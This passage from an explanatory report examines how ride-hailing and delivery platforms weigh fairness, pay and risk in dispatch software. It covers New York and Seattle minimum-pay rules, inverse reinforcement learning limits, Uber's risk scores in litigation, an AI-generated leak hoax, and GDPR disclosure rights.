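| Variation in waits within areas | −16.7% | −20.0% |
| Trips to areas the driver would rather avoid | −19.5% | −24.4% |

In Shenzhen, the share of unwelcome trips fell from 18.2 to about 14.7 per cent, just inside the limit.

In this comparison, fairness does not appear to reduce efficiency, but HCRide had room to improve on everything because the simpler software ignores the future. Measuring any loss of efficiency would require running HCRide with α at zero, which Jiang and colleagues do not include among the methods they compare. When they replaced their definition of fairness with equal waits for everyone or with max-min fairness, the average wait in Shenzhen still fell by 5.3 and 5.4 per cent respectively, so the choice of definition made little difference to efficiency. The objective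 does not include driver pay, and the comparison gives no figure for it.

### When more weight makes things less equal

In *RideSkill*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) varied a fairness setting, ρ, in a simulation of shared rides in Manhattan, using dispatch programs that a language model had written in advance. The setting scales each driver's matching scores according to how far their income so far is from the average. With ρ at 0, all drivers count equally. With ρ at 1, scores are multiplied by 2.7 for a driver whose income is one standard deviation below average and by 0.37 for a driver one standard deviation above.

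The simulation ran with and without a program that sends idle cars to busier areas. The gaps below are standard deviations across cars, so a lower number means more equality.

| | Idle cars stay, ρ = 0 | Idle cars stay, ρ = 1 | Idle cars move, ρ = 0 | Idle cars move, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests assigned to a car | 85.0% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.0% |
| Gap in orders | 1.84 | 1.75 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
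| Gap in passengers | 1.83 | 1.76 | 1.67 | 1.86 |
| Gap in distance | 2,114 m | 1,710 m | 957 m | 1,119 m |
| Gap in distance, weighted by passengers | 1,904 m | 1,715 m | 949 m | 1,134 m |

When idle cars stayed put, the fairness setting narrowed all four gaps with no visible loss. Moving idle cars without the fairness setting narrowed the gaps further. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to low earners reaching places with more demand. Adding the full fairness setting when idle cars also moved widened every gap, and the platform's total reward fell by 1.7 per cent. The averages come from only five scenarios, so small differences may be noise.

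The setting may be partly to blame because the software rescales each car's scores around zero. This makes some scores negative, and multiplying a negative score by 2.7 makes that pairing less likely. A low earner could therefore lose a mediocre trip that would have been better than none.

Narrowing the gap in distance may not make drivers' earnings more equal. Moving idle cars reduced the gap in distance by 55 per cent but the gap in orders by only 10 per cent. If a car's total distance includes empty driving, as the paper's definition suggests, sending idle cars across town evens out the distances without earning drivers anything, and they might just burn more fuel.

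### What the simulations leave out

Real drivers might respond to the fairness rule by quitting, switching to a rival app or changing their hours, which simulated drivers don't do. If the software gives priority to whoever has earned least today, someone who logs in at 9 p.m. having earned nothing ranks above someone who has made $150 in ten hours. Drivers could learn to work short shifts or split their time between apps. Sharing income could drive away the highest earners, and better pay for low earners could attract new drivers until all drivers wait longer for trips, as Hall and colleagues found after fare rises.

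A live test could measure these effects if it ran for months, but all the experiments above used simulations or past trips. Public accounts of live systems contain only hints, such as DiDi's special treatment of new drivers and Uber's fairness team, and report no separate results for either.

Most of this research also deals with how to divide money among drivers and leaves the platform's share unchanged. In the simulation by Raman and colleagues, drivers receive the whole fare, so the platform has no share. Suppose the invented platform at the start of this section takes a 25 per cent commission. Under the highest-total plan, passengers pay $533 and the platform keeps $133. It could raise Driver B from $20 to Driver A's $30 an hour by paying Driver B another $50 from that share. Driver A would lose nothing and passengers' waits would not change. The platform may need that money for insurance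 or staff, but an objective that only evens out driver income leaves this option out.

Someone also has to choose the definition of fairness and set its weight, λ, α or ρ. Raman and colleagues call the choice of definition "morally-laden" and say that it needs explicit input from the people affected. In HCRide, the researchers chose the 15 per cent limit on unwelcome trips, and they write that operators can change it to suit their goals.

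## What happens when a law puts a price on waiting time?

New York City and Seattle both set minimum pay for app-based work. Such a rule fixes one part of the trade-off in a platform's software, but the platform can still adjust other parts, such as customer fees, tips or the number of people who may log in. How it responds depends largely on whether the rule requires it to pay for standby time.

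An invented city has 200 deliveries an hour, each of which keeps a courier busy for 20 minutes. If 100 couriers are logged in and the pay is $8 a delivery, each courier makes two deliveries an hour and earns $16. Its government wants couriers to earn $24 an hour, so it could require pay of either $12 for each delivery or $24 for each logged-in hour.

| | Before | $12 per delivery | $24 per logged-in hour |
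|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers logged in | 100 | 150 | 80 |
| Deliveries per courier per hour | 2 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Earnings per logged-in hour | $16 | $16 | $24 |
| Platform's pay bill per hour | $1,600 | $2,400 | $1,920 |

Under the per-delivery rule, couriers earn $24 at first, but the higher pay attracts 50 more people and everyone ends up back at $16. The platform pays $2,400 however many log in, so it has little reason to turn anyone away. Under the hourly rule, each idle courier costs the platform $24 an hour. It therefore lets in only 80, and 20 people who used to work can't. (The example assumes that customers order as much as before, although higher prices would put some of them off.)

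### New York's formula for drivers

New York has had minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers since February 2019. The original standard was meant to give drivers $27.86 an hour, or $17.22 after expenses, according to UCLA Labor Center's *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City* (2023).

The NYC Taxi & Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) explains the calculation. For travel with a passenger in the car, the commission sets a rate per mile to cover the cost of the car and a rate per minute to pay for the driver's time. The formula then divides each rate by a utilisation rate, *U*, which is the share of logged-in miles or minutes with a passenger in the car. The drive to the pickup therefore counts as empty.

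$$\text{minimum pay}=\frac{\text{mile rate}\times\text{miles}}{U_{\text{miles}}}+\frac{\text{minute rate}\times\text{minutes}}{U_{\text{minutes}}}$$

If drivers log in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million, utilisation is 50 per cent, and a trip worth $20 by the mile and minute must pay the driver $40. Until 2025 the commission used a single utilisation rate for both the mile and minute terms, initially 58 per cent. At that rate, a trip worth $17.40 must pay $30. At 50 per cent it must pay $34.80, or 16 per cent more. Idle drivers could therefore make every trip more expensive, including trips by drivers who were rarely idle.

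The old rule also made minimum pay jump at a threshold. Each January the commission calculated utilisation for the previous year. If the result was at least 53 per cent, the formula used 58 per cent, and if it was lower, the formula used the actual figure. A fall in utilisation from 53 to 52.9 per cent would have raised minimum pay by almost 10 per cent for a year.

### Locking drivers out

The city expected the companies to keep utilisation up by taking on fewer new drivers. James Parrott and Michael Reich, the economists who studied the plan in 2018, also expected more shared rides. But according to the commission, Uber and Lyft kept signing up drivers, and shared rides fell by about 95 per cent. In 2019 and again in 2024, the companies instead locked drivers out of their apps, sometimes in the middle of a shift.

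A driver who can't log in doesn't count as idle, even if they are sitting in their car waiting to get back in. If drivers log in for 100 hours and carry passengers for 50, utilisation is 50 per cent. Shutting idle drivers out for ten of those hours raises it to 56 per cent without adding any rides.

According to citymeetings.nyc (2025), David Do, then the commissioner, testified that the main purpose was to "artificially inflate the utilization rate". Uber and Lyft objected that the city was interfering with how they run their businesses. Lyft warned that higher pay would lead to higher fares, fewer rides and too many drivers, some of whom it might have to remove. The commission replied that it had seen too little evidence of such harm since 2019, and that the companies could take on fewer drivers or reduce their cut of fares.

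Lyft is right that fares affect demand. Koustas, Parrott and Reich studied the 2019 rule and found that a 1 per cent higher price on a route meant 0.68 per cent fewer trips. A 10 per cent rise would therefore reduce trips by about 7 per cent, although passengers would spend slightly more in total.

The commission voted for new rules in June 2025, according to Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025). Companies can still restrict drivers' access to the app when business is slow, but they must now give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a company lets a driver log in, it must keep the app open to them for 16 hours, with exceptions such as the city's limits on tired driving.

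The new rules also split the utilisation rate into separate rates for minutes (53.3 per cent) and miles (68.5 per cent). That changed which trips pay well. The minimum payments below use the rates in the NYC Taxi & Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* and, for 2026, its *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026).

| Trip in an ordinary car | March–July 2025 | From August 2025 | From March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
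| 2 miles, 20 minutes | $14.93 | $15.66 | $16.19 |
| 7.5 miles, 30 minutes | $28.76 | $29.08 | $30.05 |
| 20 miles, 35 minutes | $49.46 | $47.89 | $49.50 |

In August 2025 drivers' minimum pay rose for trips slower than about 19 miles an hour and fell for faster ones. The NYC Taxi & Limousine Commission describes the change as a 5 per cent rise, which is the increase for the middle trip over the 2024 rates. In a comment to the commission, one driver called the 5 per cent figure misleading because the mileage rate had fallen by 12 per cent.

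The utilisation rates no longer update automatically, which removes much of companies' reason for lockouts but also weakens their reason to limit hiring. At the March 2026 rate of 68.1 cents a minute, the time part of the formula is worth $21.78 per logged-in hour if drivers carry passengers 53.3 per cent of the time. If that share fell to 45 per cent, it would be worth $18.39, and drivers would bear the loss until the commission voted for a new rate.

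So far the effect on drivers' incomes looks modest. Median weekly earnings before expenses ranged from about $1,100 to $1,400 between February 2025 and January 2026 (NYC Taxi & Limousine Commission, 2026), in line with the years since 2021. These weekly figures don't show how many hours drivers worked.

### New York's couriers: higher pay, fewer places

In December 2023, New York began enforcing a separate minimum pay rate for couriers, which is now $22.13 an hour before tips. Lebowitz (2026), in *'Really Precarious'*, reports that the rate covers the time spent on deliveries and some of the other time a courier is signed in. Couriers could once log in whenever they liked, but the apps have since begun to schedule shifts.

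Average hourly earnings including tips rose from $10.48 to $27.32, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January*. Weekly orders grew by 700,000, to 3.3 million. The rule didn't stop the market from growing, but without a comparison city we can't tell from these figures whether it would have grown faster if there had been no rule.

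The gain would have been larger if tips had not fallen. When the minimum took effect, Uber Eats and DoorDash made it harder to tip at checkout. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Report Shows Uber and DoorDash Drove $550 Million* puts the loss to couriers at $554 million. Since 26 January 2026 the apps have had to offer a tip at checkout, including a 10 per cent option. The department's *Delivery App Report* (2026) finds that tips rose from $1.18 to $2.29 a delivery between the four weeks before that date and the four weeks after. It is hard to explain such a sudden jump except by the change to the checkout screen.

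Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose supporters include Uber and DoorDash, accepts that pay rose but says that the rule "locked out over 42,000 workers" and that the others earned more mainly because the workforce shrank (Streetsblog NYC, 2026). The hourly rule works the same way in the invented city. The figure doesn't separate workers who had relied on the work from those who had made only an occasional delivery.

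In March 2024 the city denied that mass lockouts were happening, while the companies blamed the city for them, according to Streetsblog NYC (2024). Los Deliveristas Unidos, the couriers' group that campaigned for minimum pay, regards the lockouts and the changes to tipping as retaliation. Whether or not the platforms meant to retaliate, the rule gives them a financial reason to limit the number of idle couriers.

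Hourly pay also makes a slow courier more expensive. Lebowitz reports that DoorDash told one courier he "wasn't driving his car fast enough" before it closed his account. According to the city's October 2026 review, couriers rush and take risks because they fear losing access. A rule meant to protect pay can therefore maintain or even increase the pressure to work fast.

*Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay* (Lebowitz, 2026) alleges that large apps and middlemen are getting around the pay minimum.

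### Seattle pays for the job but not the wait

Seattle's rule took effect on 13 January 2024. For each job, a platform had to pay 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, or $5, whichever was more. Paid time runs from when the courier accepts the job until it is finished.

The city set the rate at 44 cents a minute, or $26.40 an hour, which is above the ordinary minimum wage, to make up for unpaid waiting. After the 12 per cent that the city allows for costs other than mileage, this rate matches the 2024 minimum wage of $19.97 only if couriers spend about 85 per cent of their logged-in time on jobs. They spent 56.5 per cent, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026).

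*Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) provides the best evidence on what the law changed. It uses records from Gridwise's earnings-tracking app for about six months before and after the law took effect. It mainly compares 377 of the busier Seattle couriers with 908 similar couriers elsewhere in Washington State, where no such law applied.

| Effect on busier Seattle couriers | Before the law | Change |
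|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month, among those still working | – | −26% |
| Monthly earnings, after the first month | $1,072 | about zero |

The total includes bonuses and later pay adjustments. An and colleagues found no clear fall in hours worked. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, the wait between deliveries grew by about five minutes, and couriers drove further from one job to the next, so they weren't just resting. Within three months, newcomers were making most of Seattle's deliveries. This resembles what Hall and colleagues found after Uber raised its fares, and the same thing happens under the per-delivery rule in the invented city.

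Uber Eats and Instacart stopped customers in Seattle from tipping at checkout. An and colleagues calculate that couriers' monthly earnings would have risen if tips per delivery had stayed the same. They also suggest that the companies may have changed their apps partly to turn couriers against the law, in which case its long-term effect could be better than its effect in the first six months.

The city and the companies have published very different figures. DoorDash's come from DoorDash's *Two Years Later* (2026).

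| | An and colleagues | Seattle Office of Labor Standards | DoorDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is counted | Gridwise users | Everyone on the five largest platforms | DoorDash couriers |
| Period | August 2023 – July 2024 | January 2024 – June 2025 | 2023–2025 |
| Pay | No lasting change per month | $19.98 an hour with tips, after costs | 20–25% less per hour on the app |
| Waiting | About 5 minutes longer | 43.5% of logged-in time | Nearly five times longer, at about 20 minutes |
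| Orders or sales | Fewer orders than before the law | Orders up 3.2% in a year | Sales per store up 5%, against 20–40% in three other cities |
| Customer fees | Flat fees of about $5 added | From 18.5% to 19.6% of the bill | Over 3.5 times those in the three cities |

The Seattle Office of Labor Standards has the most complete data but nothing from before the law. It reports a 3.2 per cent rise from the first half of 2024, when orders had already dropped, to the first half of 2025. The office also compares pay of $15.98 an hour before tips with earlier estimates as low as $3.17. Tips then made up as much as 48.8 per cent of earnings, so leaving them out overstates the gain.

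City officials object that the Gridwise sample leans towards heavy users and covers roughly 4 per cent of the workforce, according to GeekWire. This limits what the study can show about occasional couriers, whose earnings may have risen slightly. The findings about couriers who depend on the work are less affected, because the study compares them with similar couriers outside Seattle.

Companies know what happened on their own apps, but they choose which figures to release. DoorDash measures store sales from January 2023, a year before the law, so some of the difference between cities may predate it. Grubhub's *PayUp's Broken Promises* reports that waits grew by 110 minutes, or 578 per cent, which implies they rose from about 19 minutes to more than two hours. The city leaves out gaps of more than an hour, so its hourly figure would exclude most of a wait that long. A company that counts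 all time on the app may include people who left it open while working for a rival.

The Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2026) has since invited researchers to make the before-and-after comparison that its own report lacks.

### Is the customer fee a cost or a protest?

DoorDash added a $4.99 fee to Seattle orders. In *Seattle Council's Inaction is Devastating to Seattle Businesses, Dashers and Consumers*, it offered to drop the fee if the city cut minimum pay to $19.97 per active hour. Working Washington, a workers' organisation, calls the fee political in its *Fee report* and points out that DoorDash charged only $1.99 in New York under a similar standard.

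The fee is not obviously out of proportion to the rise in courier pay. An and colleagues found that average base pay for a Seattle delivery rose by $7.15, from $5.37 to $12.52. New York's platforms may need a smaller fee because they can save money by limiting idle couriers, while Seattle's law gives couriers a right of access to the app. Data on DoorDash's costs per order in both cities would answer much of the question of whether the fee is proportionate.

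### Set the pay, or leave it to the market?

A regulator can enforce a pay floor without seeing the weights in a platform's software, and workers can check the result themselves, as New York drivers can with the taxi commission's online calculator. People can also challenge the numbers used to set the floor. A consultant working for Uber put the cost of acquiring a car at 13.8 cents a mile, while the city's study put it at 28 cents. When Uber and Lyft objected that the city treated older cars as nearly worthless, the commission added a resale value, and the per-mile rate came out at 85 cents instead of the 87.1 cents its study had recommended. Nobody outside DoorDash or Uber has had a chance to challenge a weight in their dispatch software this way.

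Reason (2025), a magazine that favours free markets, uses the Seattle study to argue the other side, that newcomers cancel out the gain. An and colleagues conclude that such a floor raises earnings only if something limits entry and customers don't cut back too much, and that limiting entry takes away the flexibility many workers want. Someone who wants to deliver for two hours on a Friday is likely to lose most from scheduled shifts.

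New York's ride-hailing drivers come closest to meeting both conditions, because the city has stopped issuing most new licences for their cars and, when fares rise, passengers cut their trips by a smaller percentage. The city has no licence cap for couriers, so private platforms decide who can work and therefore who benefits from the law.

Leaving pay to the market also disadvantages couriers, because fast deliveries then depend partly on their unpaid waiting. The choice is partly between a smaller group of couriers with better pay and a larger group with more freedom but less money per hour, and the studies can't show which is preferable.

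From January 2027, a New York law will also require delivery apps to give couriers notice and a reason before permanently barring them, and to offer an appeal. The law doesn't cover temporary lockouts. Uber, Instacart and Amazon are suing to stop it, according to *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026).

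## Can hidden weights be worked out from outside?

New York publishes the rates in its pay formula, but outsiders have to infer most of the weights in dispatch software from the decisions the software makes. If it sends a driver on a long pickup to collect a large fare, the extra money must outweigh the extra minutes in its calculation. Several decisions like this can narrow the range of possible exchange rates between money and pickup time.

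### Two decisions and a weight

Suppose a dispatcher scores each job as the fare minus *k* dollars for every minute of driving to the pickup, and gives a driver the job with the highest score. We see two of its decisions.

| Job chosen | Job passed over | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| $30, 12 minutes away | $12, 3 minutes away | *k* is below $2 a minute |
| $14, 4 minutes away | $20, 8 minutes away | *k* is above $1.50 a minute |

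Choosing the $30 job means that 30 − 12*k* is greater than 12 − 3*k*, so nine extra minutes cost less than $18. Choosing the $14 job means that saving four minutes is worth more than $6. The weight on a minute is therefore between $1.50 and $2, and observing more decisions could narrow the range.

But this assumes we have guessed the form of the score correctly. Another dispatcher might give waiting no weight and multiply the fare by the chance that the trip is completed, which falls as the pickup gets longer.

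| Job | Chance of completion | Fare × chance |
|---|---|---|
| $30, 12 minutes away | 0.55 | $16.50 |
| $12, 3 minutes away | 0.95 | $11.40 |
| $14, 4 minutes away | 0.93 | $13.02 |
| $20, 8 minutes away | 0.62 | $12.40 |

This completion rule also ranks the $30 job above the $12 one and the $14 job above the $20 one. It is a realistic alternative to the per-minute rule because DiDi and Lyft both include the chance of cancellation in their published scores.

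The two rules would choose different jobs if the platform introduced a cancellation fee so high that every passenger waited. The per-minute rule would still choose the $14 job over the $20 one. The completion rule would switch to the $20 job, because it avoids long pickups only when the passenger might cancel. Someone who had settled on a weight of $1.75 a minute would have explained both past decisions but got the next one wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what happens after a change.

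A third decision could separate the two rules, such as a choice between a $60 job at 12 minutes and a $40 job at four. The per-minute rule selects the $60 job for any weight between $1.50 and $2 a minute. The completion rule selects the $40 job, which it scores at $37.20 against $33 for the other. But someone could then write a third formula that fits all three decisions.

Disproving a claim about an objective is easier. The software does not always choose the nearest job, because it picked the one 12 minutes away, and it does not always choose the highest fare, because it picked the $14 job.

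### Many rewards, one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward from the behaviour it produces, a problem that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace back to 1964. Their paper, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proves that knowing exactly how often the software makes each choice in each situation isn't enough to work out its reward.

Their proof covers software that favours better options but sometimes picks others. If it takes action *a* in situation *s* with probability π, this reward explains its behaviour:

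$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here *v* is the value function, γ is the discount factor, *T* is the chance of ending up in situation *s*′, and λ measures how random the choices are. For any value function we choose, the formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour.

With 100 locations and five possible actions in each, there are 500 rewards to work out. The observed probabilities supply only 400 independent facts, because the five in each location add up to 1. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each location, that the probabilities can't determine.

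An outsider therefore can't separate what a trip earns now from what its destination is worth later. Suppose one platform's reward is the fare, and another's is the fare plus $5 whenever a driver enters the city centre and minus $5 whenever a driver leaves it or logs off there. Without discounting, the additions and subtractions cancel out, so both platforms make the same choices. But someone who read the second reward might think the company was paying to fill the centre with cars.

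More data of the same kind would not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards lead to the same behaviour, they also produce the same records, so no statistical method can tell them apart.

Observing the software under different conditions can help reveal its hidden weights. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can reveal the reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a few experiments. Some ambiguity remains, such as whether the reward is in dollars or cents, but it doesn't affect any decision.

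An outsider could treat a new cancellation fee or a closed bridge as an experiment and compare a dispatch system's decisions before and after it. The comparison works only if the platform keeps the same objective throughout, which is hard to confirm. Uber retrains its value function every week, and DiDi's published weights change during the day.

Outsiders may not need to know the exact reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application. For example, a platform would choose the nearer of two jobs with equal fares under either the per-minute rule or the completion rule, so outsiders can predict that choice without knowing which rule it uses.

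### The jobs that the software passed over

So far we have seen both jobs, but in practice the driver's record would show only the $30 trip with a 12-minute pickup, not the $12 job three minutes away. If the alternative had been $25 at four minutes, we would infer from the same trip that the weight was below about 63 cents a minute. If there had been no other job, we could infer nothing about the weight. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the general point that choices reveal payoffs only relative to the options available.

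Filters can also mislead an outside observer. A filter may have removed the $20 job because that driver and passenger had reported a bad experience with each other. In that case, the choice of the $14 job is no evidence of the weight on waiting.

Batch matching makes the weights even harder to work out, because the software compares whole sets of pairings. In Lyft's example, Driver B went to the passenger five minutes away instead of the one two minutes away, because that shortened the total pickup time. If the fares were equal, someone who saw only Driver B's options would conclude that the software favored long pickups.

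Drivers can record the offers they decline, but those offers mainly reveal the driver's preferences, not the software's.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Source | What it can reveal | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data access requests | The company's own records of a worker's trips, pay and acceptance rate, and sometimes scores | Other workers and jobs that the software considered |
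| Crowdsourced screenshots | Offers as workers saw them, including ones they declined | Who else could have received the offer, and workers who didn't take part |
| Test accounts | How prices or offers differ when testers change one detail | Nearby drivers and competing requests |
| Public trip records | Completed trips across a whole city | Failed requests and idle drivers nearby |
| Company papers | Terms of the objective, and occasionally weights | Whether the live system still uses them |
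| Patents | Designs that the company wanted to protect | Whether it ever used them |
| Court documents | Internal scores, thresholds and sworn testimony | Sealed material and anything irrelevant to the case |

UK and EU law lets people request the data a company holds on them, which can reveal how it scores or classifies them. Binns and colleagues warn that obtaining the data often takes complaints to regulators and legal help. The Oxford data include the share of offered jobs that each driver accepted. Some drivers suspected that the software ignored them after they refused a job or two. A long gap after refusals in a driver's file wouldn't prove this, because a quiet evening could produce both bad offers and long gaps.

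Pooling drivers' files would reveal some of the alternatives the software considered, because one driver's trip is a job that a nearby driver didn't get. But seeing all the alternatives would take a lot of files. Suppose the software chose among ten drivers for a trip, and a random half of the city's drivers had pooled their data. If the chosen driver was in the pool, the chance that all nine others were too would be only one in 512. The Oxford sample covered about one in 390 of Uber's UK drivers.

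Screenshots are quicker to collect and show what the worker knew when deciding. Calacci and colleagues list screenshots, browser extensions and files exported from platforms as ways to gather data from many people. Workers may be more likely to save a very low offer than an ordinary one, so a collection of screenshots can prove that low offers exist but not how common they are.

Test accounts allow more control. Two testers at different distances from the same idle driver could request rides at the same moment, which would come close to the experiments that Amin and Singh describe. Any other driver or passenger nearby could spoil the test, and Consumer Reports faced the same difficulty when it compared prices.

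Trip records from New York and Chicago are good for measuring averages. Company papers are the best source for the form of an objective, but they may report weights from a simulator, as DiDi's does, or describe only part of the score, as Uber's does.

The Intercept (2021) describes a 2019 Uber patent for a driver safety score that combined passengers' feedback with data from phones. The patent is good evidence that Uber had the idea, but not that it used the score in dispatch.

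### A list of rejected matches

Lawsuits over sexual assaults by Uber drivers have revealed unusual detail about one part of how Uber matches drivers with passengers. Uber's Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, or S-RAD, gives each possible pairing of driver and passenger a risk score from 0 to 1. Uber's thresholds for blocking a trip vary by city and time of day, according to Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent*. The trip in that case, in the Phoenix area in 2023, scored 0.81, above the local late-night average. Sunny Wong, Uber's director of applied science, testified that the score is for comparing matches and is not a probability of assault.

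The jury held Uber liable because the driver was its apparent agent, but rejected claims that the company had been negligent or had designed a defective product, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits* (2026).

Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, defends the system in *Uber's record on safety is clear* and credits it with a 10 per cent fall in the rate of reported sexual assault and misconduct. She argues that blocking every trip the software flags as risky would leave people stranded outside bars at night. This is a trade-off between safety and getting a ride, but neither Nilles nor the trial coverage states how much weight the system gives each.

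Accounts of how night work affects a driver's score also seem to conflict. Nilles writes that the software may favour drivers with a strong record of late-night trips when a new passenger leaves a nightlife area. Courthouse News reports that a high rate of night and weekend requests makes a driver's score riskier. Both could be true if the software counts experience separately from how often a driver seeks night work, but a driver can't tell from these accounts whether working late helps or hurts.

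In May 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Uber to list every match that it scored and treated as available for the trip in question (*Pretrial Order No. 44*, 2026). For each match, Uber must give the driver's recorded or inferred gender, the risk score, and the calculated wait or distance. The order covers all new cases and 200 existing ones that the plaintiffs choose.

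A list like this could put a limit on a weight. Suppose the software chose a driver four minutes away with a score of 0.8 over one nine minutes away with a score of 0.4. If it minimises the wait plus *c* times the risk score, then:

$$4+0.8c<9+0.4c,\qquad\text{so } c<12.5$$

The software would accept less than 1.25 minutes of extra waiting to lower the risk score by 0.1.

The list still leaves out fares, drivers' future earnings and other passengers who needed the same drivers. Uber also takes no action based on the risk score for a "holdout group" of trips, so its choices in that group would reveal nothing about *c*, but the order requires Uber to say whether a trip was in the group. All the trips in the litigation led to allegations of sexual misconduct or assault, so they are not a representative sample of Uber's matches.

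The public can't see these lists because the fact sheets containing them are confidential. Hundreds of other records in the litigation have been under seal, according to The New York Times' *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (2025). Uber can disclose only the alternatives it has saved. The court asked the company about this in April 2026, according to the parties' *Stipulation re Extension of Time to File Response re S-RAD Preservation* (2026).

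### The "desperation score"

A leak can seem conclusive when so little is public, even if it is false. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes a January 2026 post by an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be an engineer at a food delivery company. The user alleged that the company gave couriers a "desperation score". The software supposedly gave high scores to couriers who usually logged on at 10 p.m. and instantly accepted every $3 order, then stopped showing them well-paid orders. The post drew 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views.

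Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer article, asked the user for proof and received a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge. Newton uploaded it to Google's Gemini, which can detect hidden watermarks in images made by Google's AI tools, and Gemini identified most or all of the image as generated or edited by Google AI. The Verge separately found that the badge appeared to be AI-generated and read "Uber Eats" instead of "Uber", according to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated*.

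The user also sent Newton an 18-page paper on a system called "AllocNet-T", supposedly from Uber's behavioural economics division. Its charts and formulas fooled him at first. A former ride-hailing engineer then pointed out mistakes in it, and said that companies describe experiments in narrow documents and don't write down sinister plans. The paper supported every claim in the post, including some unrelated to the score, and proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying and arguments. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user said goodbye and later deleted their Signal account.

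The evidence against the post is less direct. The Verge concluded that the text was "probably" AI-generated, according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. But a real employee could also use AI to write a post. Harry Campbell, founder of The Rideshare Guy, called the post's description of priority delivery verifiably false, according to Restaurant Business. DoorDash, Uber and Grubhub said the claims did not apply to them.

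The post was a hoax, so it is not evidence that any platform uses a desperation score. But exposing it doesn't show how real platforms use couriers' acceptance records. A courier who sees only $3 orders at 10 p.m. can't tell whether the software is withholding better ones, is giving them to closer couriers, or has none to offer.

Newton writes that he would once have found such a document highly credible, because few people would spend so long making one as a prank. AI can now produce one in minutes. Even a detailed leaked table of weights would therefore need support from a second source or the company's own records.

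## What must companies disclose by law?

Few laws clearly require Uber to publish the weight its software gives each input, though doing so could settle many arguments about the software. Some laws require platforms to list the inputs, such as distance and traffic. Others require them to disclose outcomes, such as what the passenger paid and what the driver got. Without the weights, a driver who knows that distance and expected earnings both count can't tell whether a minute of driving to the pickup offsets 20 cents or $2 in expected earnings. European law comes closest to requiring platforms to disclose the weights.

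### Europe's right to an explanation

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software makes certain decisions about them. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Companies may still make such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires them, but they must let the person contest the result.

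Metikoš (2023) describes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* how lawyers disagreed for years about how much a company had to explain. Sandra Wachter and colleagues argued that a company only had to describe in general terms how its system works. Their critics replied that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal seemed to side with the critics on 4 April 2023. London drivers had asked Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company then operating in Britain, how their software matched drivers with passengers, calculated fares and scored drivers for fraud. The court held that drivers were entitled to know which factors the software considered and their weighting at an aggregate level. The companies also had to explain a decision fully enough for a driver to understand the reasons for it.

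On paper, then, the ruling covers the weights, but only for decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš criticises this limit and argues that the wording of the GDPR allows a broader reading. Austria's data protection authority adopted one in 2020, when it granted a request about a system that was not fully automated.

The limit matters most for account closures, because a company can have an employee approve each one. A token check isn't enough, and Eurofound reports that the court found Uber's human reviews were only a symbolic act. Dispatch software produces decisions every few seconds, so a person could hardly review each one. The court treated both assigning rides and calculating prices as automated decisions, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

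### Why a percentage may not be enough

The court did not order Uber to publish an exchange rate, and a weighting "at an aggregate level" might not reveal one. Suppose a platform tells drivers that pickup time counts for 60 per cent of a match and expected earnings for 40 per cent. Suppose also that, like DiDi, it divides each quantity by its typical spread before applying the weights, and that the spread of pickup times is four minutes.

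| Typical spread of earnings | Effect of one minute on the score | Effect of one dollar on the score | One minute offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15 | 0.4 ÷ 8 = 0.05 | $3 |
| $16 | 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15 | 0.4 ÷ 16 = 0.025 | $6 |

The platform could truthfully disclose "60 and 40" in both cases, even though a minute is worth twice as much money in the second. A driver would also need the units and the spreads to work out how much a minute is worth. A vaguer answer, such as "pickup time matters most", would be consistent with almost any amount.

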